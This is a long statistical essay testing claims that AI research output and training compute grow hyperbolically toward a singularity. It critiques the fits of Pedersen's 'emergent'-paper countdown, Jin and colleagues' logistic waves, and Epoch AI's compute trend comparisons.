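The hyperbola with q = 3 is harder to dismiss. It predicts 4.7 times the October 2022 level by July 2026, while an exponential with a 23-month doubling time predicts 3.9 times. A change in cross-listing habits could easily produce a gap of that size. Anyone who wants to defend a pole in AI papers can also choose a higher q, but the pole then comes at a later date.

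### Doubling times from yearly counts

Counts for 2015, 2020 and 2025 allow a rough version of the doubling-time test. arXiv's report *Submissions by Category since 2022* starts too late, so the figures below come from an unofficial compilation of yearly category totals. For 2025, the compilation's cs.AI figure is about 2 per cent below the 45,050 entries in *Authors and titles for 2025*, and its cs.LG figure is about 3 per cent below the 46,004 that MoClaw obtained from arXiv's data interface. The figures for 2015 and 2020 have not been checked in this way.

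| Category | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | Doubling time, 2015–2020 | Doubling time, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cs.AI | 1,109 | 7,397 | 44,014 | 1.8 years | 1.9 years |
| cs.LG | 2,484 | 25,872 | 44,729 | 1.5 years | 6.3 years |

The doubling time for cs.AI barely changed, and the second value happens to match the 23 months reported by Krenn and colleagues. The doubling time for cs.LG quadrupled.

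We can also test the curves out of sample by drawing them through the 2015 and 2020 counts and comparing their predictions for 2025 with the actual counts. For cs.AI, an exponential predicts about 49,300 papers, which is about a tenth too high. A gently bending hyperbola, with q = 10, predicts about 77,000. With q = 1, the pole falls in 2021, so the hyperbola gives no valid prediction for 2025. For cs.LG, the exponential predicts about 269,000 papers, but the actual number was around 45,000, and any hyperbola would have done worse.

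arXiv's totals for all of computer science cover a longer period. They rise from the 254 articles in *Article statistics for 1995* to 1,279 in 2005, 47,408 in 2019 and 136,823 in 2025. The doubling time was 4.3 years over the first of these intervals and 2.7 over the next, so growth did accelerate. A straight line through those two doubling times, placed at the middle of their periods, reaches zero in about 2032. It also predicts a doubling time of 1.3 or 1.4 years for the period from 2019 to 2025. The actual figure was 3.9 years.

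An analyst using only data through 2019 would have found real acceleration and a plausible pole date, but no sign of what came next. Part of that acceleration probably came from computer scientists adopting arXiv, and adoption has to slow once most of them use it.

### The jump in 2025

Comparisons over five years can hide a recent change in the growth rate. MoClaw compares the latest four quarters with the four before and finds growth of 77.9 per cent in cs.AI, 47.6 per cent in cs.LG and 45.4 per cent in cs.CL. At 77.9 per cent a year, cs.AI doubles in about 1.2 years. If the 77.9 per cent figure is right, there were about 25,400 cs.AI papers in 2024, and the doubling time between 2020 and 2024 was about 2.2 years. Growth in cs.AI would therefore have sped up sharply in 2025.

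MoClaw's figures warrant some caution. It gives two totals for 2025, 114,888 and 147,565. In one place it attributes both to the same three categories, and in another it attributes the larger to four. It also uses a rule of thumb to say that the number of papers in its set of categories doubles every 2.3 years, but at its growth rate of 30.7 per cent the exact figure is 2.6 years. It describes that growth rate as remarkably steady over seven years, but also says that the categories are accelerating.

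Monthly cs.AI listings also rose within 2025, from 2,534 entries in January to 4,912 in October. Much of this rise was seasonal. Over the same months, listings for all computer science, including cross-lists, rose by 59 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for cs.AI. By December the cs.AI count had fallen to 3,517, according to *Authors and titles for December 2025* (2025).

The case for a hyperbola depends mostly on whether the faster growth continued, and so far it has not. *Authors and titles for 2026* had 19,667 cs.AI entries by 10 May, or about 4,600 a month, compared with an average of about 3,750 in 2025. If growth of 77.9 per cent a year had continued from the middle of 2025, the monthly figure for early 2026 would have been close to 5,600. July 2026, with 4,580 entries, was no higher than the spring. Before any seasonal correction, the doubling time since 2025 is between 2.3 and 3.6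 years, depending on which months one uses. Computer science had relatively few papers in the early months of 2025, so the true doubling time for spring 2026 may be somewhat shorter. MoClaw expected its three categories to pass 200,000 papers in 2026, which requires growth of 74 per cent. In the spring, cs.AI, the fastest-growing of the three in 2025, was only about 23 per cent above its 2025 level.

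#### Cross-listing

MoClaw attributes part of the rise to labelling, because authors now add cs.AI to papers that fit better in another category. The size of this effect is unknown, but a rough calculation suggests how large it could be. About 30 per cent of all computer science papers in 2025, including cross-lists, carried the cs.AI label. The share in 2019 was probably around 9 per cent, judging by MoClaw's count of 3,407 cs.AI papers for 2018 and the compilation's 7,397 for 2020. By these figures, the number of cs.AI papers grew about ninefold in six years, with a factor of 2.7 from the growth of computer science as a whole and a factor of 3.3 from the rising share.

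A rising share can mean more research on AI, more use of the label, or both. Either way, the share can't keep rising for long. If cs.AI continued to double every 1.9 years while all computer science doubled every 4.2 years, every computer science paper would carry the cs.AI label in a little over six years. After that, the category could grow only as fast as computer science. The total number of computer science papers is therefore a ceiling like the one in a logistic curve, except that it rises over time.

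#### AI-assisted writing

Language models make papers quicker to write, and they also let people produce something that resembles a paper with hardly any research. engrXiv (2025), a preprint server for engineering, describes a large influx of submissions that sound technically plausible but prove unsound on inspection. Its moderators now decline roughly half of what they receive. A physicist commenting under Woit's post kept a folder of poor AI-generated papers in his area of particle physics, which grew from one new paper a month to one a week over 2025.

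These reports establish that such papers exist, but give little indication of how much they affect the counts. The hep-th counts by original date put a rough limit on the effect for one field. From the start of January to mid-February 2026, hep-th received 928 papers, against 820 in the same weeks of 2025, an increase of 13 per cent. If papers arrive independently, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 42 between two such counts. The difference of 108 is about two and a half times that, in line with Woit's estimate of two to three standard deviations. So there may be an effect, but it is far smaller than a doubling. AI researchers may well have taken up the tools faster than theoretical physicists, so the figure can't be applied to cs.AI.

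Faster writing may also raise the growth rate only temporarily. If a field's output doubles every 23 months, it grows by 44 per cent a year. If new tools then let everyone write 50 per cent more papers, with adoption spread over two years, growth would rise to about 76 per cent in each of those years and then return to 44 per cent. The higher rate is close to MoClaw's figure for cs.AI, and a hyperbola fitted during the second year would have a pole in the near future. Truly hyperbolic growth would require the gain in output per researcher to keep growing, and to grow faster as papers accumulate. A levelling-off in 2026 fits a one-off gain better, although it doesn't prove that AI-assisted writing caused the jump.

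#### Changes in arXiv's rules

Moderation affects the counts in the opposite direction. Another commenter under Woit's post argues that arXiv's rules on endorsement (who may vouch for a new author) and moderation have changed so much that submission figures are hard to interpret, and that fast rejections probably rise with submissions. If so, the published counts understate how much people are submitting. The mathematician John Baez adds that moderators move some suspect papers on category theory to the general mathematics category, so the count for a specialist category can fall even when people are writing just as many papers.

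Changes in how arXiv displays papers can also affect the counts. According to another comment on Woit's post, arXiv began showing revised hep-th papers with their full abstracts sometime in the year before the post, which gives authors an extra reason to post revisions. Those revisions would add to the surge in counts by most recent date but would not change counts by original date.

None of these comments measures the effect of a rule change on cs.AI. The flat months of 2026 could reflect stricter moderation, a fading boost from writing tools or ordinary variation. An analyst could partly separate these explanations by counting each paper only under its primary category and comparing submissions received with papers accepted.

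### Slower growth in other databases

The number of AI papers grows more slowly outside arXiv. Ahmad, Batcha and Jahina (2019), in *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications*, counted AI papers in Web of Science, a database of journal and conference literature. Their yearly counts rise from 527 in 2008 to 2,085 in 2017, a doubling about every 4.5 years. They report doubling times that fall from 1.10 years in 2009 to 0.45 years in 2017, but these are far too short because of the formula used to calculate them.

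The discrepancy comes from their "relative growth rate". A growth rate should compare two values of the same quantity and divide by the time between them. Ahmad and colleagues instead take the logarithm of the cumulative total and subtract the logarithm of that year's output:

R = ln(papers from 2008 to year t) − ln(papers in year t)

They then divide 0.693 by R to get the doubling time. But R depends mainly on how many years have gone into the total. Suppose a field publishes exactly 1,000 papers every year. In its second year the total is twice the yearly output, R is ln 2 and the "doubling time" is one year. By the tenth year the total is ten times the yearly output and the "doubling time" has dropped to 0.30 years, in a field that isn't growing at all. With steady growth of 16.5 per cent a year, the average rate in their data, the formula gives 1.12 years for 2009 and 0.41 for 2017. The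 values they report are almost the same. (For 2011 they also enter a wrong logarithm, which makes R negative.)

The yearly counts do show some real acceleration. Their doubling time fell from 7.5 years in 2008 to 2012 to 3.0 years in 2013 to 2017. So Ahmad and colleagues are right that doubling times shortened, but their figures are several times too small. A doubling time of 0.45 years would mean that output more than quadruples every year.

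A much slower trend appears in Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, who find that AI papers and patents double only every ten years. They explain this with a production function, an equation from economics that relates output to its inputs:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here Y is the output of papers, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. They set α at 0.2, based on the share of research organisations' output that doesn't go to pay, rather than fitting it to the paper counts. With that value, computing power has to grow 32-fold to double the output of papers if nothing else changes, because 32^0.2 = 2. That is five doublings, which take ten years at two years each.

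This differs in several ways from a doubling every two years on arXiv. Douglas and Verstyuk look at many decades, with only one data point per decade before 2000, so their average includes long periods before deep learning. They also study publications in general, while an arXiv count rises both when researchers write more papers and when more researchers post their papers there. In the last decade, the number of papers in their data was mostly below the model's predictions, while the arXiv categories were growing fast. That would make sense if part of arXiv's growth came from researchers changing where they publish.

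The slow trend is still hard to reconcile with the Web of Science counts, which doubled in the last three years they cover. Douglas and Verstyuk also find that patents sped up after 2012 and grew about as fast as their benchmark measures, which double every 2.5 to 3 years. Their ten-year figure describes the long run and doesn't rule out a recent acceleration. It shows how much the answer depends on the start date and the database.

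### A logistic curve fitted to running totals

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* that AI develops in waves, each of which follows a logistic curve, and that the present wave was at its fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040. They begin by fitting curves to the cumulative number of arXiv papers that mention "large language model" in the title or abstract. A logistic curve has a higher R² than an exponential, which they take as evidence against exponential growth.

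The comparison was almost bound to favour the logistic curve, because with a distant enough ceiling it can match any exponential, and R² doesn't penalise its extra parameters. The logistic formula also includes a free baseline, which helps it fit running totals that start from zero in an arbitrary year. An exponential without a baseline would be at a disadvantage even if the number of papers published each year grew at a constant rate.

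The main analysis by Jin and colleagues does penalise extra parameters. It fits five curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950 and compares them by AIC, where lower is better. The sum of three logistic waves scores 168.55, a log-periodic power law 168.88 and a single exponential 443.68. The log-periodic curve, which other researchers use for financial bubbles, combines a power law that runs towards a critical date with oscillations that quicken as the date approaches. The difference of 0.33 between the first two scores is negligible. On this measure, a curve with a critical date fits the data about as well as one that levels off, so the fit gives little support to the conclusion that a singularity is unlikely to come soon. Jin and colleagues describe the log-periodic curve only as a weaker baseline. Its percentage errors are larger, averaging 15 per cent against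 3 per cent for the logistic sum, probably because the early totals are small.

As a cross-check, they fit single logistic curves to running totals of arXiv papers from 2008 to 2023, without testing other models. For all AI papers, the curve's midpoint falls in late 2024, after the last data point. The data therefore don't show the predicted slowdown, and the ceiling of about 389,000 papers is extrapolated from the part of the curve before growth slows.

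For computation and language (cs.CL), the midpoint falls in early 2022, within the data, so later counts can test the predicted decline. On the fitted logistic curve, yearly output peaks at about 4,000 papers around 2022 and falls to about 3,100 in 2025. MoClaw counts 23,753 cs.CL papers in 2025, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. The levels aren't comparable, since MoClaw includes cross-lists and the two counts may differ in other ways, but the category grew when the curve predicted a decline.

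## The singularity date fitted to papers that mention "emergent"

The 2034 pole date mentioned in the first section comes from a narrower arXiv count than those above, covering only papers that use the word "emergent". Cam Pedersen published it in February 2026 in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a blog post he calls "unhinged", with a countdown to the millisecond. The precision is a joke, but the fitting method is real, and someone else could easily use it in earnest. Its main flaw is that it can misidentify an ordinary exponential as a hyperbola.

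### Five series, one pole

Pedersen collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models
- tokens per dollar, or how much text a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major model releases
- the number of arXiv papers on "emergent" behaviour in the previous twelve months
- the share of code written by Copilot, a coding assistant

He rescales each series to run from 0 to 1 and inverts the release intervals, so that a shorter gap scores higher. He takes the logarithm of tokens per dollar because the raw values span five orders of magnitude and a single cheap model would otherwise dominate the fit. He does not take the logarithm of the paper counts.

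To each series he fits

y = k/(t_s − t) + c

This is a hyperbola with its power q fixed at 1 and a free baseline c. The only difficult part of the fit is choosing t_s, because once t_s is chosen, the formula is a straight line in 1/(t_s − t) and ordinary regression gives k and c.

Pedersen found that if all five series had to share one pole date, the smallest total error always came from the latest date he allowed. The algebra explains why. The first term of the formula can be written as a series:

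k/(t_s − t) = (k/t_s)·(1 + t/t_s + t²/t_s² + …)

If the pole is far away, the terms from t² onwards are tiny. The baseline c can offset the constant term, and a large enough k can give the remaining straight line any slope. A straight line is therefore the limit of a hyperbola as its pole moves to infinity, and a search for the best fit to noisy, roughly linear data will keep moving t_s further away.

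He therefore changed the rule and examined each series separately. He calculated R², the share of the variation that the curve explains, for each candidate date. He counted a series as hyperbolic if R² peaked at some finite date and then declined. If R² kept rising as the candidate date moved further away, he counted the series as linear and did not use it to set the date. Only the "emergent" papers met the test for hyperbolic growth.

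Pedersen also repeated the analysis with one series left out at a time. Without the paper counts, the date jumped to the edge of the search range, while leaving out any other series changed nothing. This shows that the date comes from the paper counts, but it doesn't test whether they follow a hyperbola.

Two of the other series, an exam score and a share of code, cannot have a pole because they cannot exceed 100 per cent. The Copilot series also has only two points, so a curve with two free coefficients fits it perfectly for any t_s.

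### People accelerating and machines not

Pedersen acknowledges most of these limits. He says that the date rests on one series, that five series are too few, that MMLU is close to its ceiling and that the cost data are uneven. He would add harder benchmarks, purchases of computing power and salaries. He doesn't expect infinitely many papers in 2034. He interprets t_s as the point by which the present trend must end, either by levelling off or by turning into something new.

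His more serious conclusion is that human attention is accelerating, not machine capability. The machine measures look linear to him, while the number of papers in which researchers notice and name new behaviour follows a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. He links this to social strain that is already visible, such as the 1.1 million layoffs announced in 2025. Employers explicitly attributed more than 55,000 of those to AI, about 5 per cent of the total. Such figures would be just as compatible with exponential growth in the number of papers, or with no particular curve.

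Pedersen's contrast between people and machines also depends on how he prepared the data. Tokens per dollar follow a straight line on a log scale, which means they grow exponentially, but he calls the series linear. If the paper counts also grew exponentially, they would curve upward on their ordinary scale and could be mistaken for hyperbolic growth. His comparison could therefore classify the two series differently even if they grew in the same way.

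Pedersen also argues for a hyperbola on theoretical grounds, because better AI yields better research tools, which yield better AI. Feedback of this kind can speed up growth without creating a pole. In Ord's analysis, a quantity cannot reach infinity at a finite date if each round of feedback takes a fixed time, however fast the improvements grow. The rounds have to get shorter, with their length approaching zero. For papers, that would mean reading earlier work, running an experiment and writing up the result in ever less time, with no minimum.

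### A false pole from exponential data

The R² test compares hyperbolas with one another and, through the most distant pole dates, with a straight line, but never with an exponential. A noiseless series that doubles every two years shows what can go wrong. Its values at years 0 to 5 are 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83, 4 and 5.66.

A straight line through these six points has an R² of 0.942. The best-fitting hyperbola, with its pole at about year 8.9, has an R² of 0.9997. As the pole moves later, R² falls towards the line's value, and it is 0.993 for a pole at year 12. By Pedersen's rule, the series is hyperbolic and has a singularity just under four years after the last observation, although the series never goes to infinity.

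| Year | Exponential (the actual data) | Hyperbola fitted to years 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.96 |
| 5 | 5.66 | 5.67 |
| 6 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 11.3 | 14.4 |
| 8 | 16 | 33 |

Within the fitted years, the largest error is about 0.04, far too small to notice in real counts. The hyperbola then overshoots by 7 per cent in year 6 and 28 per cent in year 7, and is twice as high as it should be in year 8.

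Refitting the curve after year 8, using all nine points, gives a new pole at about year 11.3. With three more years of data, the predicted singularity is about 2.4 years later. R² still peaks, at 0.999, so the series passes again. Someone who had announced the first date could present the second as a small revision, even though the pole doesn't exist.

Curves other than exponentials have the same problem. A distant pole adds a small t² term to a straight line, which improves the fit whenever the data curve upward. Almost any rising series that curves upward will therefore have its highest R² at a finite pole date. Pedersen dismisses polynomials because they never reach infinity in finite time, but t² also passes his test. Over years 0 to 5, a line fits t² with an R² of 0.921, and a hyperbola with its pole at about year 8.4 fits it with an R² of 0.996.

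A logistic curve also passes the test if all the data come from before its midpoint, where it still bends upward. Pedersen expects the curve either to level off as the hype fades or to give way to something new, but a series that will level off can pass the test and yield a pole date, as a true hyperbola can.

Even a straight trend can pass the test by chance. If the noise around it is random, the points will curve slightly upward about half the time, although R² may then peak at a date too far ahead for the search to find. Pedersen describes the peak for the "emergent" papers as clear and unambiguous, so noise probably doesn't explain it, but exponential growth remains a very plausible explanation.

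### The confidence interval

Pedersen also calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the pole. He moves t_s earlier and later until the fitting error grows by more than noise would explain, as judged by a standard F-test. The calculation assumes that the true curve is a hyperbola with q = 1, so the interval only shows which pole dates fit about as well as the best one under that assumption.

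On the six exponential points above, the same procedure gives an interval from about year 8.3 to year 9.7. This interval is wrong because an exponential has no pole, and it also excludes the later estimate of 11.3. It is narrow because the errors in the fit are small. The F-test treats those errors as random noise, but in this example they come entirely from fitting the wrong curve.

### One word in a growing literature

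Even a perfect fit would not show what a count of "emergent" papers measures. If 5 per cent of AI papers used the word every year, and the number of AI papers doubled every 1.9 years, as it did in cs.AI between 2020 and 2025, the count of "emergent" papers would also double every 1.9 years, close to the rate in the worked example. The count would pass the R² test even though researchers had become no more interested in emergence. If the share of papers using the word also grew by a constant percentage each year, the count would grow exponentially at a faster rate, but it would still have no pole.

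Researchers also use "emergent" for abilities that seem to appear only in larger language models, for languages that artificial agents develop among themselves, and for "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to behave badly on a narrow task makes it behave badly on others. A new use can turn the count into a mixture of exponentials, so even if a hyperbola fit better than a single exponential, that would not show that the growth is hyperbolic.

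Authors may also stop using "emergent" because they find a more specific term or because the word has become too common to tell readers much. The count would then level off or fall while research on the same behaviour continued. The count can also rise when authors apply a fashionable label to work they would have done anyway. Pedersen's reading depends on the word tracking attention in a stable way, and we can't check that with a single keyword.

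If an analyst records the twelve-month total every month, each total shares eleven months of papers with the one before. Five years of monthly records then provide 60 points but only five non-overlapping totals. As with cumulative totals, a standard F-test therefore overstates the precision of t_s.

Using twelve-month totals also shifts the date, because a count for all of 2025 describes the middle of the year better than the end. Suppose monthly output followed a hyperbola with q = 1, and each total were dated to the end of its period. With time measured in years, the twelve-month total would be close to k/(t_s − t + ½) as long as the pole was still several years away. A hyperbola fitted to these totals would put the pole about six months too late. Dating each total to the middle of its period removes most of the error. The singularity date is given to the millisecond, but the choice between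 these two datings moves it by about half a year.

### Reception and repair

The post received 1,370 points and 748 comments within four days on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Pedersen reports one correction in it. A reader, Connor Shepherd, noticed that three MMLU scores were wrong, and Pedersen corrected them and reran the fit. The date didn't change, as expected from his leave-one-out analysis. Nobody seems to have published a replication of the "emergent" series or a formal critique of the R² rule.

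In the withdrawn comparison on METR's time horizons, the exponential fit better once *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential model* compared both curves on equal terms. Pedersen's post has no such comparison to correct because it doesn't fit an exponential.

Adding one is easy. The natural rival is

y = a·e^(bt) + c

The exponential has three free parameters (a, b and c), and so does the hyperbola (k, t_s and c). The analyst can therefore compare their errors directly, without a penalty for extra parameters. A logistic curve with a baseline has four parameters, so it does need a penalty, as does a piecewise exponential.

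A quicker fix is to apply Pedersen's rule to the logarithm of the counts, as he already does for tokens per dollar. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line and no longer produces a peak in R², so a peak would be evidence of superexponential growth, though not enough to show a pole.

The fit should also use "emergent" papers as a share of all AI papers in the same categories and period, to remove the effect of the field's growth. This share is closer to what Pedersen wants to measure, which is how much of researchers' attention the topic gets. The counts should cover separate quarters or years and use original submission dates.

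Finally, the analyst should hold back at least the last year of data and predict it with each curve. In the worked example, the hyperbola is only 7 per cent too high one year ahead, which ordinary variation in a keyword count could hide. The gap grows to 28 per cent two years ahead, so holding back two years is better if enough data remain for the fit.

Repeating the fit each year would also show whether the pole date moves. The date should stay near 2034 if the counts follow Pedersen's formula, but if they are growing exponentially, it should keep getting later, as it did between year 5 and year 8 of the example.

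## Training compute and the comparison with Moore's law

The evidence of accelerating growth is stronger for training compute than for the number of arXiv papers. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and has doubled every five or six months since. But the published figures show only that one change of pace, whereas hyperbolic growth requires the doubling time to keep shortening. The figures also need careful reading, because companies rarely publish the compute used to train a model and analysts have to estimate it.

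### Estimating the compute behind one model

An analyst who knows a model's design can count the operations. For each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model reads in training, every connection in the network needs one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the connections afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per connection, or parameter, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the rule

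training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × epochs

where an epoch is one pass through the data. An analyst can also multiply operations per training step by the number of steps. The Transformer of 2017, the design behind today's language models, needed about 930 million operations per token. At 25,000 tokens per step and 300,000 steps, the total is 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

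If the design is unknown, the hardware can give an answer:

training compute = chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach, typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs. For iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on a single V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations a second and 30 per cent utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

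OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the main text of its 2018 study of training compute, applies both methods to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and the results differ by only 7 per cent. But the methods agree this closely only when the guess at utilisation is good. OpenAI usually assumed 33 per cent, while Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) often assumed 10 per cent, which gives a figure less than a third as large for the same chips and training time.

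When a company doesn't disclose a model's training compute, analysts sometimes estimate it by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know. Epoch AI labels its estimates as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 31. GPT-4 is in the least certain group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports. If compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of 31 represents more than two years of growth.

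An error in the compute estimates changes the measured growth rate if it drifts over time, but not if it affects every model equally. If true growth is fourfold a year and the estimates go from accurate to three times too high over five years, measured growth is about fivefold a year.

### Choosing the models

Analysts usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, and the slope depends on which models they include. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* counts a model as notable if it meets any one of several criteria, including more than 5,000 citations, a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results or high training cost. Staff can also add models at their discretion. New models have had little time to collect citations, so cost may matter more in selecting them, which would bias the recent data towards large models.

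Epoch AI defines "frontier" models as those that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released. The compute needed to qualify rises over time. Epoch AI's "large-scale" category instead has a fixed threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which excludes the small early models, so a line fitted to that category would be too flat.

In 2024 Epoch AI got very different growth rates from one database. The doubling times below follow from its rates.

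| Models included | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models (top ten) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models, older definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7-fold | 6.4 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 3.7 months |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 5.2 months |

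Training compute for language models grew so quickly because they started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. After that, its growth slowed to the pace of the frontier. Someone who looked only at language models up to 2020 could easily have mistaken the catch-up for a lasting acceleration. The size of the frontier group matters much less, since growth is between 5.2-fold and 5.4-fold a year whether the group is the top five, the top twenty or any number in between.

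### What Moore's law leaves out

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people often apply it loosely to computing speed. Training compute also depends on how many chips a developer uses and for how long, so it can grow faster than Moore's law even if chips keep improving at the same pace.

Training compute for frontier models has grown 4.17-fold a year since 2018, according to Epoch AI. The speed of each chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Chip speed therefore doubled about every two years, the pace of Moore's law, but this accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute (measured on a log scale). Most of the rest came from using more chips for longer.

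A graph that starts with chip speeds and continues with total training compute would bend upward because it switches from one quantity to another. The chip trend itself may not be purely exponential over the very long run, since Nagy and colleagues rejected a single exponential for computing speed.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) made the comparison with Moore's law famous. It reported that compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, while Moore's law would have given only sevenfold growth. An earlier wording, which AI Impacts preserves, gave twelvefold because it assumed that Moore's law meant a doubling every 18 months instead of every two years. Both versions compare whole training runs with single chips. OpenAI attributed the growth in compute mainly to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

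### Sixty years of doubling times

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and found a clear change in its growth rate around 2010. The results appear below with OpenAI's figures and later ones from Epoch AI.

| Source | Period | Systems | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months |
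| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | about 15 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, notable models | 2010–2024 | 333 | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models | 2020–2026 | top five at release | 5.2 months |

OpenAI's estimate of a 3.4-month doubling time is the outlier. It came from a small sample that ended with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that generated its own training data by playing enormous numbers of games. Sevilla and colleagues place AlphaGo Zero in a separate group of large-scale models that started around late 2015 and used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the existing trend predicted. Compute in OpenAI's sample grew 300,000-fold in about five years, which means it doubled every 3.3 months. If AlphaGo Zero had used a hundredth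 of the compute, the same calculation would give 5.2 months.

AlphaGo Zero then made growth appear to stall. Sevilla and colleagues recount an argument by Alex Lyzhov, who pointed out that GPT-3 in 2020 used only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero in 2017. He concluded that the doubling time had risen to more than two years. With both groups in one small sample, a single exceptional system could make growth look explosive before its release and stagnant after it.

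#### A pole in 2021

Combining the doubling time from before 2010 with OpenAI's figure for 2012–2018 makes growth look hyperbolic. If we plot the doubling times at the midpoints of their periods, 21.3 months at 1981 and 3.4 months at 2015, a straight line through them reaches zero in mid-2021. An analyst in 2018 could have presented that as the date of a singularity in training compute.

If we use the larger dataset's doubling time of 5.7 months, the line reaches zero in late 2028, which is still in the future. But the line also predicts a doubling time of about 2.6 months for the years since 2020, or 25-fold growth a year. The actual doubling time is 5.2 months, twice as long.

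Doubling times show no sign of steadily shortening within the deep-learning period either. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.3 months for 2010–2016 and 6.7 months for 2016–2022 when they included all models. The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so this isn't good evidence of a slowdown, but hyperbolic growth requires doubling times to shorten.

The acceleration around 2010 looks real. OpenAI later added older systems and also found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. But Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 systems covering 58 years, too few to tell a sudden change from a gradual one. They also saw no jump in the level of compute at the start of deep learning. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI acknowledged that compute could have accelerated smoothly over the longer period. Its published tests cover only the years from 2010.

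### Epoch AI's test for hyperbolic growth

Epoch AI compared a simple exponential with three alternatives: an exponential whose growth rate changes at some date, one whose level can also jump at that date, and a hyperbola. It used 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, and ran the same comparison on smaller groups of models.

Epoch AI compared the fits mainly by BIC, where lower is better. It chose each break date to give the lowest BIC, but required at least ten models on either side. It also repeated the fits on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how often each alternative beat the exponential. The table gives each candidate's BIC minus the exponential's, so a positive number means the exponential did better.

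| Candidate | Notable models: BIC difference | Preferred in resamples | Frontier models: BIC difference | Preferred in resamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate | +6.2 | 42% | −37.9 | 100% |
| Break with a jump | +9.5 | 46% | −44.2 | 100% |
| Hyperbola | +2.7 | 24% | +36.7 | 0% |

For notable models, no alternative was robustly better than the exponential. The hyperbola came closest on BIC, 2.7 points behind. With 333 models, BIC adds a 5.8-point penalty for one extra parameter, so the hyperbola's closer fit must have recovered 3.1 points. If growth were exponential, a gain at least that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. Resampling duplicates some models, which tends to favour more flexible curves, so the 24 per cent figure probably overstates the support for the hyperbola.

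Cross-validation slightly favored the hyperbola. Epoch AI divided the models into ten parts, predicted each part from the other nine and averaged the squared errors. The average was 3.24 for the hyperbola and 3.27 for the exponential, but the difference was not robust. Each part in this kind of test normally includes both early and late models, so the test mostly measures how well a curve fills gaps in the data rather than how well it predicts later years.

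The result is much clearer for frontier models. After January 2018, growth in their training compute slowed to 3.3-fold a year, whereas a hyperbola requires the growth rate to rise. Without AlphaGo Zero and its sister system AlphaGo Master, which distort the trend, growth slowed to 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small for the hardware available, so developers could scale them up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, but it isn't confident in this explanation.

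The hyperbola's score of +36.7 on frontier models is suspiciously bad. A hyperbola with a free q can closely approximate an exponential, so it should lose by at most 5.8 points, the maximum penalty for its extra parameter. The fitting procedure may have restricted q or the pole date, or stopped too early. The exponential would still have won on BIC with a better fit, but the result rules out only hyperbolas with a visible bend, not those with a pole in the distant future.

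#### Why acceleration remained possible

Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration among notable models. The best-fitting change in growth rate came in December 2018, after which compute grew 5.6-fold a year. But the 90 per cent interval for the date runs from November 2013 to October 2023, and the one for the new rate from 3.9-fold to more than 100,000-fold a year. The upper end is probably so high because the last segment held barely ten models in some resamples.

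Estimates from a short recent period are also too imprecise to help much. Between February 2022 and May 2024, compute for notable models grew 4.4-fold a year, with an interval from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. That interval corresponds to doubling times from about 20 months, the pace before 2010, down to the 3.4 months that OpenAI reported.

Epoch AI also reports growth rates based only on models released before GPT-3, which can be tested on later data. Training compute had been growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, exponential growth at these rates would reach between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is within that range.

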